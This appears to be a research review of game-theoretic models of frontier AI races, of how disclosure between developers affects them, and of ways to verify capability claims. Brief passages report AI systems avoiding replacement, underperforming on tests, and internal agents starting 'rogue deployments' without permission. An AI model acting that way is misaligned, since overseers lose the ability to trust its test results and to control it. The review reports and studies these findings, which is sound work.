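If the firms have agreed on a date to stop, a firm can either stop then or keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Its gain from stopping on time is the loss it avoids by not waiting for proof. If there is no agreed date, its gain from stopping first is the difference in payoff between leading a rational rival to stop and racing forever. The table gives both gains for three speeds at which news travels.

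| News rate | Average delay | Gain from stopping on the agreed date | Gain from stopping first | What happens at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.56 | 1.25 | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 | 1 | 3.13 | 3.50 | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.92 | 5.09 | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by racing until there is proof, which undermines an agreement to stop together. At odds of 0.09, joint stopping breaks down when the news rate rises above about 0.43, and stopping first does not become viable until the rate reaches about 1.79. Improving monitoring to a rate between these two therefore ends joint stopping without making it viable to stop first.

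This harmful range exists only when trust is very low. In the example, it appears when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at roughly 7% to 12%. With more trust, stopping first becomes viable before joint stopping fails. Different hazards and profits would move these limits, so the example does not give a general level of trust at which monitoring backfires.

Firms may fail to stop even when stopping first is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever. When the odds that a firm is rational are 0.09, the limit is about 90% with a news rate of 2, and 30% even if news is instant. At even odds, it is below 1% with a news rate of 2. In this example, a large increase in trust therefore lowers the limit much more than faster monitoring does. And if there really is only an 8% chance that each firm is rational, there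 will almost always be at least one that races on whatever the other learns.

### Progress that rivals cannot yet see

Stopping for good is an extreme form of restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold, the level of development that safety research can handle, advances at a steady speed g. Disaster can strike only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the hazard may grow with the firm's distance above it.

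Firms that keep level with the threshold are "pacing", and firms that develop at full speed are racing. A firm's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it actually is. There are three cases:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
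- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, both firms prefer a race, even though it will eventually end in disaster if the hazard persists. The upper limit is the extra growth a firm gets from its own speed when its rival races. If the hazard is greater than this, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival does not.

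In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and the discount rate is 3, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.4 per unit of current profit from pacing and 0.345 from racing. Both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

In this model, firms count only their own lost profits. With an effective hazard of 0.4, they would choose to race even though disaster would strike after about 2.5 units of time on average. More information about each other would not change that choice, because the firms do not disagree or misunderstand each other. Faster progress in safety research would help, because it lowers both limits.

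Information matters in the middle case. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and releasing it, and assume that rivals cannot see a capability until its release. In the model, a firm can therefore race secretly for a time L before its rival notices and starts racing too, and it keeps the lead it has built. How far AI companies' internal systems are ahead of their public ones is a separate, factual question.

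Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9 above the threshold. Secret racing is then worth 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L), where L is the lag. With no lag this is 0.345, the value of an open race. It reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61. With a longer lag, each firm would gain by cheating, so pacing would collapse. At a lag of 0.61, a cheat's lead would keep its profits about 36% higher than in a level race.

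The longest lag that allows pacing depends heavily on the hazard.

| Constant hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

These figures do not give a tolerable lag for real companies because the unit of time is arbitrary. For example, if firms discounted future profits at 30% a year, a discount rate of 3 would make each unit ten years. But the table does show that secrecy is most damaging when firms see the danger as only slightly greater than the rewards of racing.

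Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. An outside evaluator working within the company, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, could shorten the lag before rivals learn of that progress. In the contest models, a firm that sent information usually helped only its rival. Here, sharing information also benefits the firm, because a rival that can see it pacing has less reason to race. But openness doesn't guarantee pacing, because with any lag, both firms racing is also an equilibrium. The firms still need a way to settle on the better outcome.

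### Publishing the research itself

Firms could share their discoveries as well as information about their progress. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while each adds to a shared risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field.

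In Gan's main case, three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements rather than measurements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In Gan's case, all laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately. Each laboratory's discoveries would then advance everyone's systems, so none could get ahead by speeding up, and each would bear the whole risk that its research added. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, two teams that know they are level take no precautions, because a small sacrifice of safety can still win the prize.

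Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases come late, leave out some private research and reach foreign rivals. A laboratory that secretly kept its best findings would again have a chance to win. *The IAEA Solution* examines a narrower exchange, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. This pact can be self-enforcing under some conditions.

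Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, it can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but it does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains just as much from speeding up. If every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, still far above the risk under a common rule. Auditing safety work therefore does not replace information or rules about the pace of development.

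### When a report may be false

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, news about a rival may arrive late but is always true. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm receives a report that its rival has stopped only if the rival has stopped. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, release reveals a rival's capability exactly. Neither model lets firms make false claims, though *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) does address the verification of AI restraint.

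The example from *Racing to Ruin* suggests how such claims might affect a firm's decision to stop. Suppose a firm hears an unconfirmed claim that its rival has just stopped, and that the rival will never stop if the claim is false. The firm faces the same choice as when deciding whether to stop on an agreed date, except that the credibility of the claim replaces trust in the rival. If confirmation would be slow to arrive, the firm should stop even if the claim has only about a 7% chance of being true. If confirmation would arrive at a rate of 2, the firm should wait for it unless the claim has at least an 18% chance of being true.

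A firm that is determined to race forever gains from claiming that it has stopped, because racing is worth 1.67 to it if its rival stops at once but 1.18 if the rival races too. A firm that has really stopped also wants its rival to know. Both kinds of firm would therefore send the same message, and the rival would learn nothing from it, as with other cheap talk between rivals.

Hidden progress raises a similar problem. If a firm could give its evaluator false test results or hide its best system, the actual lag between development and disclosure would be longer than the reported one. With a hazard of 0.9, a reported lag of 0.3 would be short enough to sustain pacing, but if the firm could conceal its progress for another 0.4, it would gain by cheating. A rival that suspected concealment would have to decide whether to keep pacing, even if the firm was reporting honestly.

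## How far AI developers fit the contest models

Chen's result assumes that two firms each privately receive a noisy signal about what winning is worth to the other, that their valuations are independent, and that the loser gets nothing. AI developers do not fully meet any of these conditions, and the differences do not all affect the result in the same direction.

### What rivals can see

Developers learn a lot about a rival when it releases a model. Anyone can then test the model, and the company usually publishes benchmark scores and a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Every rival sees these at the same time, so they are public signals.

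Governments have begun to require such publications. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires published safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission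 could begin fining them in August 2026.

These duties give more information to governments than to rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that incident reports typically go one way, from industry to an authority. The published frameworks show a company's rules rather than its progress. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to models used internally, but finds it unclear who inside the company can halt a deployment.

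Some developers also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that in March 2025 all of them signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared material including safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

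Information sharing among Frontier Model Forum members is the closest existing practice to Chen's private signals, but it concerns danger rather than who is ahead. The two overlap, since a warning that a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided is also evidence of general progress. A warning sent to every member is a public signal within the group. The full agreement is not public, as the forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders cannot tell how the exchange works in detail or whether anyone enforces it.

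In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their findings in August (OpenAI, 2025; Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes tests for tendencies such as flattering users, trying to avoid being replaced and helping with misuse, with some external safeguards switched off. The exercise showed that close competitors can give each other unusual access, but it did not cover unreleased models, which would have shown more about who was ahead.

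Much of AI developers' private information is now about their unreleased models. The evaluator METR spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

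Rivals could read that headline estimate but little of the evidence behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's finding that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

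Private information of the right kind therefore exists, but developers publish it, give it to governments or evaluators, or keep it to themselves. No known arrangement gives each rival its own noisy signal about the others' progress. An evaluator could in principle provide one. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 2026, six METR employees had roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, except for model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material. But METR publishes its findings, so rivals all learn the same thing. Under present practice, the gain that Chen found from private signals is mostly unavailable, and the less predictable results for public signals apply.

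### Lower costs and head starts

Chen's signals are about how much a rival values winning, but almost everything AI developers disclose is about what their systems can do. These two kinds of information are interchangeable if the only effect of greater capability is to lower the cost of further progress. As Szech pointed out, a firm with half the usual costs competes like one that values the prize twice as much, although its spending and profit are half that firm's.

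If every strong firm in the two-firm example has low costs and values winning at 1, each firm earns 0.125 on average when it knows nothing or everything about its rival. When both firms receive private signals of accuracy 0.65, each earns 0.166, a third more. A firm that withholds its signal while its rival shares earns 0.2, so firms are still tempted to withhold. The equivalence requires cost to rise in proportion to effort, so it fails if a developer reaches a limit, such as a shortage of chips, that extra money cannot quickly remove.

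AI assistance with research is a plausible source of lower costs. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are weak evidence, and measured progress had only about doubled. In its review of a February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and wording, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

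An existing lead works differently from lower costs. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), each contestant's effort is added up over two stages, so effort in the first stage becomes a head start in the second. Similarly, a developer with a better model has already done work that its rival still has to do.

Suppose winning is worth 1 to both firms, and both know that one starts 0.5 ahead. The laggard would never spend more than 1, so the leader can guarantee a win by spending 0.5. In equilibrium, the leader spends 0.125 on average and the laggard 0.375. If neither firm has a head start but winning is worth 2 to one and 1 to the other, the firm that values winning more spends 0.5 on average and the other 0.25. A firm with a head start can therefore spend less than its rival, while a firm with lower costs or more to gain spends more.

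The benchmark result that knowing everything and knowing nothing are equally good also no longer holds when firms have head starts. Suppose each firm has a head start of either 0 or 0.65, with equal probability, and knows only its own. A direct calculation gives these results.

| What each firm knows about its rival's head start | Payoff per firm | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.5 |
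| A private signal of accuracy 0.65 | 0.3025 | 0.395 |
| Everything | 0.1625 | 0.675 |

When a laggard knows nothing about its rival, it spends at most 0.5, because half of all rivals are out of reach. A firm with a head start beats the laggard without spending and earns 0.5 on average. When both positions are known, two firms with equal head starts compete away the whole prize. A laggard facing a leader sometimes spends enough to jump past it, so the leader must spend 0.35 to be sure of winning. A firm with a head start earns 0.65 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 0.325 on average.

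As before, noisy private signals help because firms often save effort that would not change the result. A firm that withholds its signal while its rival shares earns 0.325, so it still gains by withholding. In this version of the model, the case for partial private disclosure still holds when firms differ in capability rather than valuation. The case against full disclosure is stronger, because with any head start smaller than the value of the prize, firms do worse with full disclosure than with none.

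### Shared methods and shared benchmarks

AI developers buy many of the same chips, read the same published research and hire each other's staff, so their positions are probably correlated. A firm that has made a breakthrough should expect its rivals may have made it too.

Role-playing exercises suggest how this might develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which participants played governments and AI companies. Teams often reached the game's most advanced form of AI at the same time, and the theft of models or secret methods was one of the most common events. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, and the game's rules may have encouraged close finishes, so they illustrate what could happen but don't measure how close real developers are.

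Correlation between firms' positions matters even without disclosure, because a firm that infers from its own position that its rival is close competes as hard as one that has been told so. In the two-firm example, each firm's expected payoff falls from 0.25 to zero as the chance that their positions match rises from one half to two thirds.

The errors in the signals may be correlated too. If developers judge each other by the same benchmark, a flaw in it could mislead all of them. Suppose the two private signals, each with accuracy 0.65, are always both right or both wrong. A weak firm that sees "high" then knows its rival is either strong and correctly saw "low", or weak and wrongly saw "high". In effect, both firms get the same information about whether they are evenly matched. Each again earns 0.25, so the gain from partial disclosure disappears. That gain came from contests in which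 only one firm was misled, and a shared benchmark makes such contests rarer.

### More than two rivals, and prizes for the losers

The Forum alone has six members, and they do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. With more rivals, a firm has less profit for information to protect. If six firms compete in the example, each with even odds of being strong, and all know each other's strength, a firm earns something only when it is strong and the other five are weak. This happens one time in 64, so its expected payoff is 0.016, compared with 0.25 when there are two firms. With six firms, the expected payoff is also 0.016 if no firm knows anything about its rivals.

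This does not settle whether disclosure reduces effort in a contest with more participants. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) shows that when individual contestants with independent private values decide whether to enter, full disclosure always lowers their total investment. Chen, Serena and Wang found that full disclosure tends to raise effort when there are many contestants whose valuations are strongly correlated. There are several AI developers and their valuations are probably correlated, so the second finding is more worrying in their case. Neither result covers noisy private signals. If only some developers exchanged information, the others could also keep their own progress secret and benefit from any drop in the participants' effort.

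In Chen's contest, the loser gets nothing. But several AI companies now sell competing models, and one that falls behind can keep many of its customers. If a loser keeps half of what winning would have been worth, only the other half is at stake. All efforts then fall by half, and so does the amount firms gain from signals. In the two-firm example, each firm would earn 0.875 without signals and 0.903 with them, a gain of about 3% instead of 22.5%. Developers would have less reason to spend heavily, or to take part in a complicated exchange of signals.

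Restraint is also easier when the loser still gets something. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* compares a race in which the winner takes everything with one in which the loser shares some of the benefits. With sharing, a catastrophe does not have to be as bad before two countries can both prefer to pause. However, companies may believe that a future system will give its owner a permanent advantage, even if today's market has room for several sellers. Their behaviour would then depend on that expected advantage rather than on today's market.

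### Effort that yields products and risk

Under the welfare formula used earlier, partial private disclosure benefits society if a unit of effort is worth less to outsiders than it costs the firm. For AI developers, that value is hard to estimate and could be positive or negative, because their research produces useful tools but may also lead sooner to systems that nobody can control. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote in response to METR that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks increase.

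It also matters which effort a developer cuts. If disclosure led two companies to stop duplicating an expensive training run, outsiders might lose little. If it led them to spend less on safety tests, total effort would also fall, but the world would be worse off. A rise in effort could likewise mean more safety research or less time for testing. The contest models do not distinguish between these cases, so a finding that disclosure reduces effort does not by itself show that disclosure would make AI safer.

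### When disclosure teaches the rival

In Chen's model, learning how strong a rival is does not make a firm stronger, but in AI research, evidence that a system has a capability may also show how to build it. McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He accepted that outsiders could no longer fully check METR's work.

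The head-start example shows why a leader would resist disclosure. When both firms know the size of the lead, the leader's expected profit equals its head start, and total effort equals 1 minus that head start. If a disclosure cuts the lead from 0.5 to 0.4, the leader loses 0.1 and total effort rises by 0.1. The laggard gains nothing on average, because its extra effort offsets its better chance of winning. In this case, knowledge spillovers give the leader a further reason not to disclose and make disclosure worse for the firms' combined profit.

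Other disclosures teach rivals less. A benchmark score can show that something is possible without explaining how, though it may still direct a rival's research. News about a jailbreak helps other developers protect their models but reveals little about training. This may explain why the Forum's members have agreed to exchange such information while Anthropic withholds the causes of its acceleration. Deciding what to share is hardest when the same facts matter to both safety and competition. CNA's report cites a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and laboratories, who said that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

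The effect reverses if everyone publishes everything at the same time, as in Gan's model. A leader that discloses alone does not get this benefit, and partial publication can reduce its lead without removing anyone's reason to race.

### Calming the race or showing that it is close

Whether disclosure would reduce AI developers' effort depends a good deal on what they already believe. In the two-firm example, let m again be the probability that the firms have the same valuation. Total effort is 0.75 when the firms are certain to differ (m = 0). It rises to 1.67 when m is two thirds, then falls to 1.5 when they are certain to match (m = 1).

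If developers already assume that they are evenly matched, with m at two thirds, they compete away the whole prize, so information cannot lower their profits. If an independent body truthfully told them whether they were matched, total effort would fall from 1.67 to 1.25 on average, and each would earn 0.167 instead of nothing. Some would learn that the race was not close after all. This is a serious argument for disclosure in an industry where companies cannot see each other's best systems and may assume the worst, as the United States did about Soviet missiles.

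If developers start out less sure, at m = 1/2, the same message has mixed effects. Pairs that learn they are equal raise their effort from 1.25 to 1.5, while the others cut theirs. Average effort falls, but an equal pair still becomes more dangerous if its extra effort takes the form of skipped safety work. The race models show this danger more directly, since rivals who know they are close take fewer precautions when a small lead is likely to decide the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, near-equal countries with too little fear of catastrophe race even if both recognise that the race will probably end in disaster.

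METR's report could have had either effect. A rival whose progress had also doubled might have concluded that it was level with Anthropic, while one whose progress had not might have concluded that it was behind and should use AI more heavily in research to catch up. But a rival that had feared an even greater acceleration could have relaxed. No available evidence shows how developers responded. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported. METR did not publish until November 5, so its public findings cannot explain that support.

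Sharing evidence of restraint is safer than sharing evidence of capability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a situation in which both countries prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing alone. Each therefore needs to know whether the other will pause. Credible assurance that it will removes a reason to race, whereas news that the other side is close may add one. The two kinds of evidence overlap, because a developer can hardly prove that it has stopped at a certain level of capability without revealing something about that level. Still, the distinction favours sharing information about pauses, safety procedures and incidents over regularly ranking who is ahead.

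### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose using knowledge spillovers as an incentive. A leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which in return stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

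In their model, two states choose in each period whether to do research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Enough discoveries lead to transformative AI, which brings lasting benefits to the state that gets there first and lasting costs to the other. Neither state knows how many discoveries that will take. The leader can give the laggard any part of the knowledge it lacks.

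Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race begins again. While the agreement holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gives up the chance to be first but gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both also face fewer accidents, because only the leader is trying anything new.

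The agreement works only if the gap is large enough that the laggard prefers a steady supply of the leader's knowledge to a poor chance of winning, but small enough that the leader will share its knowledge to remove the laggard as a threat. In one numerical example, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather keep its knowledge.

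Higher stakes can make such a bargain easier. In that example, when losing the race does less harm, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share, whatever the gap between them. The bargain also requires smaller advances to be moderately valuable. If they are very valuable, no gap allows an agreement, and if they are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without one.

Paying a laggard to stop racing can work less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid but shared nothing, its lead would grow until it no longer needed to pay, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse to stop. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. The advantage of sharing knowledge over paying is greatest when small discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

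The agreement can sometimes hold even if one side cannot see what the other is doing. In one version Stafford and Trager examine, the laggard can do research in secret but may still choose not to if accidents would be very damaging or the breakthrough is far off. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader must share one at fixed intervals. If bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the laggard cannot tell this from cheating. Each version hides only one side's behaviour, so neither shows that an agreement would survive if both sides could cheat in secret.

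The main historical parallel is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons technology. Countries without such weapons objected, and the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have been capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. But security guarantees also helped keep that number low, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, so sharing knowledge may strengthen the rival it is meant to restrain.

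AI developers currently exchange information on quite different terms. Under the Forum's agreement, members share knowledge about dangers, with no known promise of restraint in return, and Anthropic guards the knowledge that a laggard would most want. A company that accepted the trade would have to give up frontier research, which may be the main reason investors value it, and competition authorities could treat its promise as an agreement not to compete. The leader would also have to reach a deal with several laggards, and any of them could refuse and keep racing. The proposal fits two governments better than a group of companies, provided each government can control its own developers.

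## How a claim about an AI system's capability can be checked

Before a developer agrees to exchange signals or hold its systems at a certain capability level, it will want to know what its rivals' systems can do. The usual evidence is a test score, which shows what a system did with particular instructions, tools and computing power. The same system might have done more with better instructions or more time, so a test can prove that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one.

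The developer also chooses which system to submit, so a rival that sees a genuine, carefully measured score still does not know whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model.

Scores can also be too high. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found strong signs that about half of the 31 models it examined had been trained on leaked test questions. Another study they cite found that one laboratory privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. If the scores of 27 equally good versions differed only by chance, the best score would be, on average, about two standard deviations above their true level.

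### From testing effort to accuracy

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how testing effort affects the accuracy of evaluators' estimates. They place dangerous abilities on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that evaluators have tests for different levels. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which a test detects an ability. Tests above the system's true level never detect one, so in this model the estimate can be too low but never too high.

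Suppose a regulator wants to know when a system passes a danger threshold T, and the system's true level is y. The chance that the tests miss this is

exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from T to y, and r(u) is the tests' sensitivity at level u. If sensitivity is constant at k, the chance of a miss is e^(−k(y − T)).

In one of Bova and colleagues' examples, the threshold is 5, and evaluators either keep up their testing at all levels or run short of good tests above level 6. The table gives the chance of a miss for a system just past the threshold and for one at the top of the scale.

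| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance of missing a system at level 6 | Chance of missing a system at level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 14% | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 14% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 61% | 41% |

Bova and colleagues give several reasons sensitivity may fall at the highest levels. Competition draws money away from testing, abilities may grow faster than evaluators can design tests for them, and some systems may have incentives to underperform.

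These results differ from the signals in Chen's model, which are wrong equally often about strong and weak firms. Suppose a strong developer's best system is at level 8 and a weak developer's is at level 4, with a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level. The tests place the strong developer above the threshold 78% of the time and the weak one never. If a developer is equally likely to be strong or weak before testing, a positive result proves that it is strong, while a negative result leaves an 18% chance that it is strong. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, a negative result looks the same but leaves a 33% chance. A rival therefore cannot interpret a negative result without knowing how hard the evaluators tried, and a developer that tests itself could easily exaggerate its effort.

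### Five ways of checking

A rival may want to check the result a developer reports, how often that kind of test is right, or whether the developer left anything out. No existing method checks all three.

| Method | Content | Accuracy | Completeness | What a rival learns | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator with internal access | Yes | Partly | Partly | Whatever the evaluator publishes | In use, with the developer's consent |
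| Rivals test each other's systems | Yes | Partly | No | Detailed results | Tried on released models |
| Agreed tests in secure hardware | Yes | Partly | No | Only the agreed results | Piloted on a model that runs on one chip |
| Cryptographic proof of a score | Yes | Partly | No | The score and the model's architecture | Prototype |
| Monitoring of computing use | No | No | Partly | How much a developer trains, and when | Needs years of work |

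### Evaluators and rivals as testers

In February and March 2026, METR examined the internal models of four competitors: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about their abilities and the pace of progress. METR wrote each company a private report. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, but could not veto the public report as a whole.

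METR ran tests itself, so it did not have to take the companies' results on trust. Checking that the companies had disclosed their best models was harder, because an outsider depends largely on the companies to identify them. Information about internal use and progress helps, because a hidden model would probably leave traces in both.

Each company could also leave without METR announcing it, at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. This gives outsiders less reason to treat silence as bad news, since they cannot draw conclusions from a company's absence if they do not know it took part.

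Rivals can learn little from METR's public report about who is ahead. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, and its main finding concerned all four companies. It judged that their internal AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these very hard to shut down.

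When rivals test each other directly, each can choose tests it trusts, but the results can quickly become outdated. Anthropic and OpenAI's 2025 exercise covered only released models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the two companies published their findings.

Extending such an exercise to unreleased systems might harm the firms by revealing too much to each of them. A rival that can run any test on a developer's best system gets nearly full disclosure, which removes the gain from partial information in the contest models. The tester also reveals information, because a developer that runs its own system can usually read the tester's questions.

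### Tests inside sealed hardware

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a position paper from 2025, argues that outside evaluation works only if both sides can keep their secrets, and that existing methods do particularly little to protect the evaluator's. Trask and colleagues try to solve this with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A test proceeds in four steps:

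1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on.
2. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator its questions, both encrypted.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
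4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they have agreed should receive them. It then shuts down.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first use of this method on a commercial developer's own model. AVERI, a non-profit evaluation institute, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test. Neither institute could see the model, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined notes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

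The pilot still required AVERI to trust Google in several ways. Google's engineers could not remove all the company's proprietary code in the time available, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor restrict to approved functions. Outsiders could not build an exact copy of the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The method is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against a user, but in the pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test. Two rival firms would do better to use a third company's computers.

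Legal agreements and code review are bigger obstacles than speed. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5% of computing power, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that protected and unprotected systems run almost equally fast on newer chips after tuning. Another obstacle is that the largest models need many chips working together, which the pilot did not attempt.

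The protection needed depends on who might attack. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks current enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them to protect state secrets from the United States or China. Two companies might therefore accept a test that governments would refuse.

An enclave can show that an agreed test ran on the model the developer loaded. Keeping the questions secret makes the result more accurate, because the developer cannot train the model to answer them. But the enclave cannot show that the questions drew out everything the model can do, or that the developer loaded its best model.

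### Proving a score mathematically

A cryptographic proof does not require anyone to trust a cloud provider or chip manufacturer. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first decides how to score the model. The developer then publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test material only after that. The developer runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights earn the stated score. The developer cannot switch models after seeing the test, because the proof would fail.

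For the main operations they covered, Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. Trask and colleagues describe frontier models as growing beyond trillions of weights, which makes them at least 75 times as large as the 13-billion-weight model.

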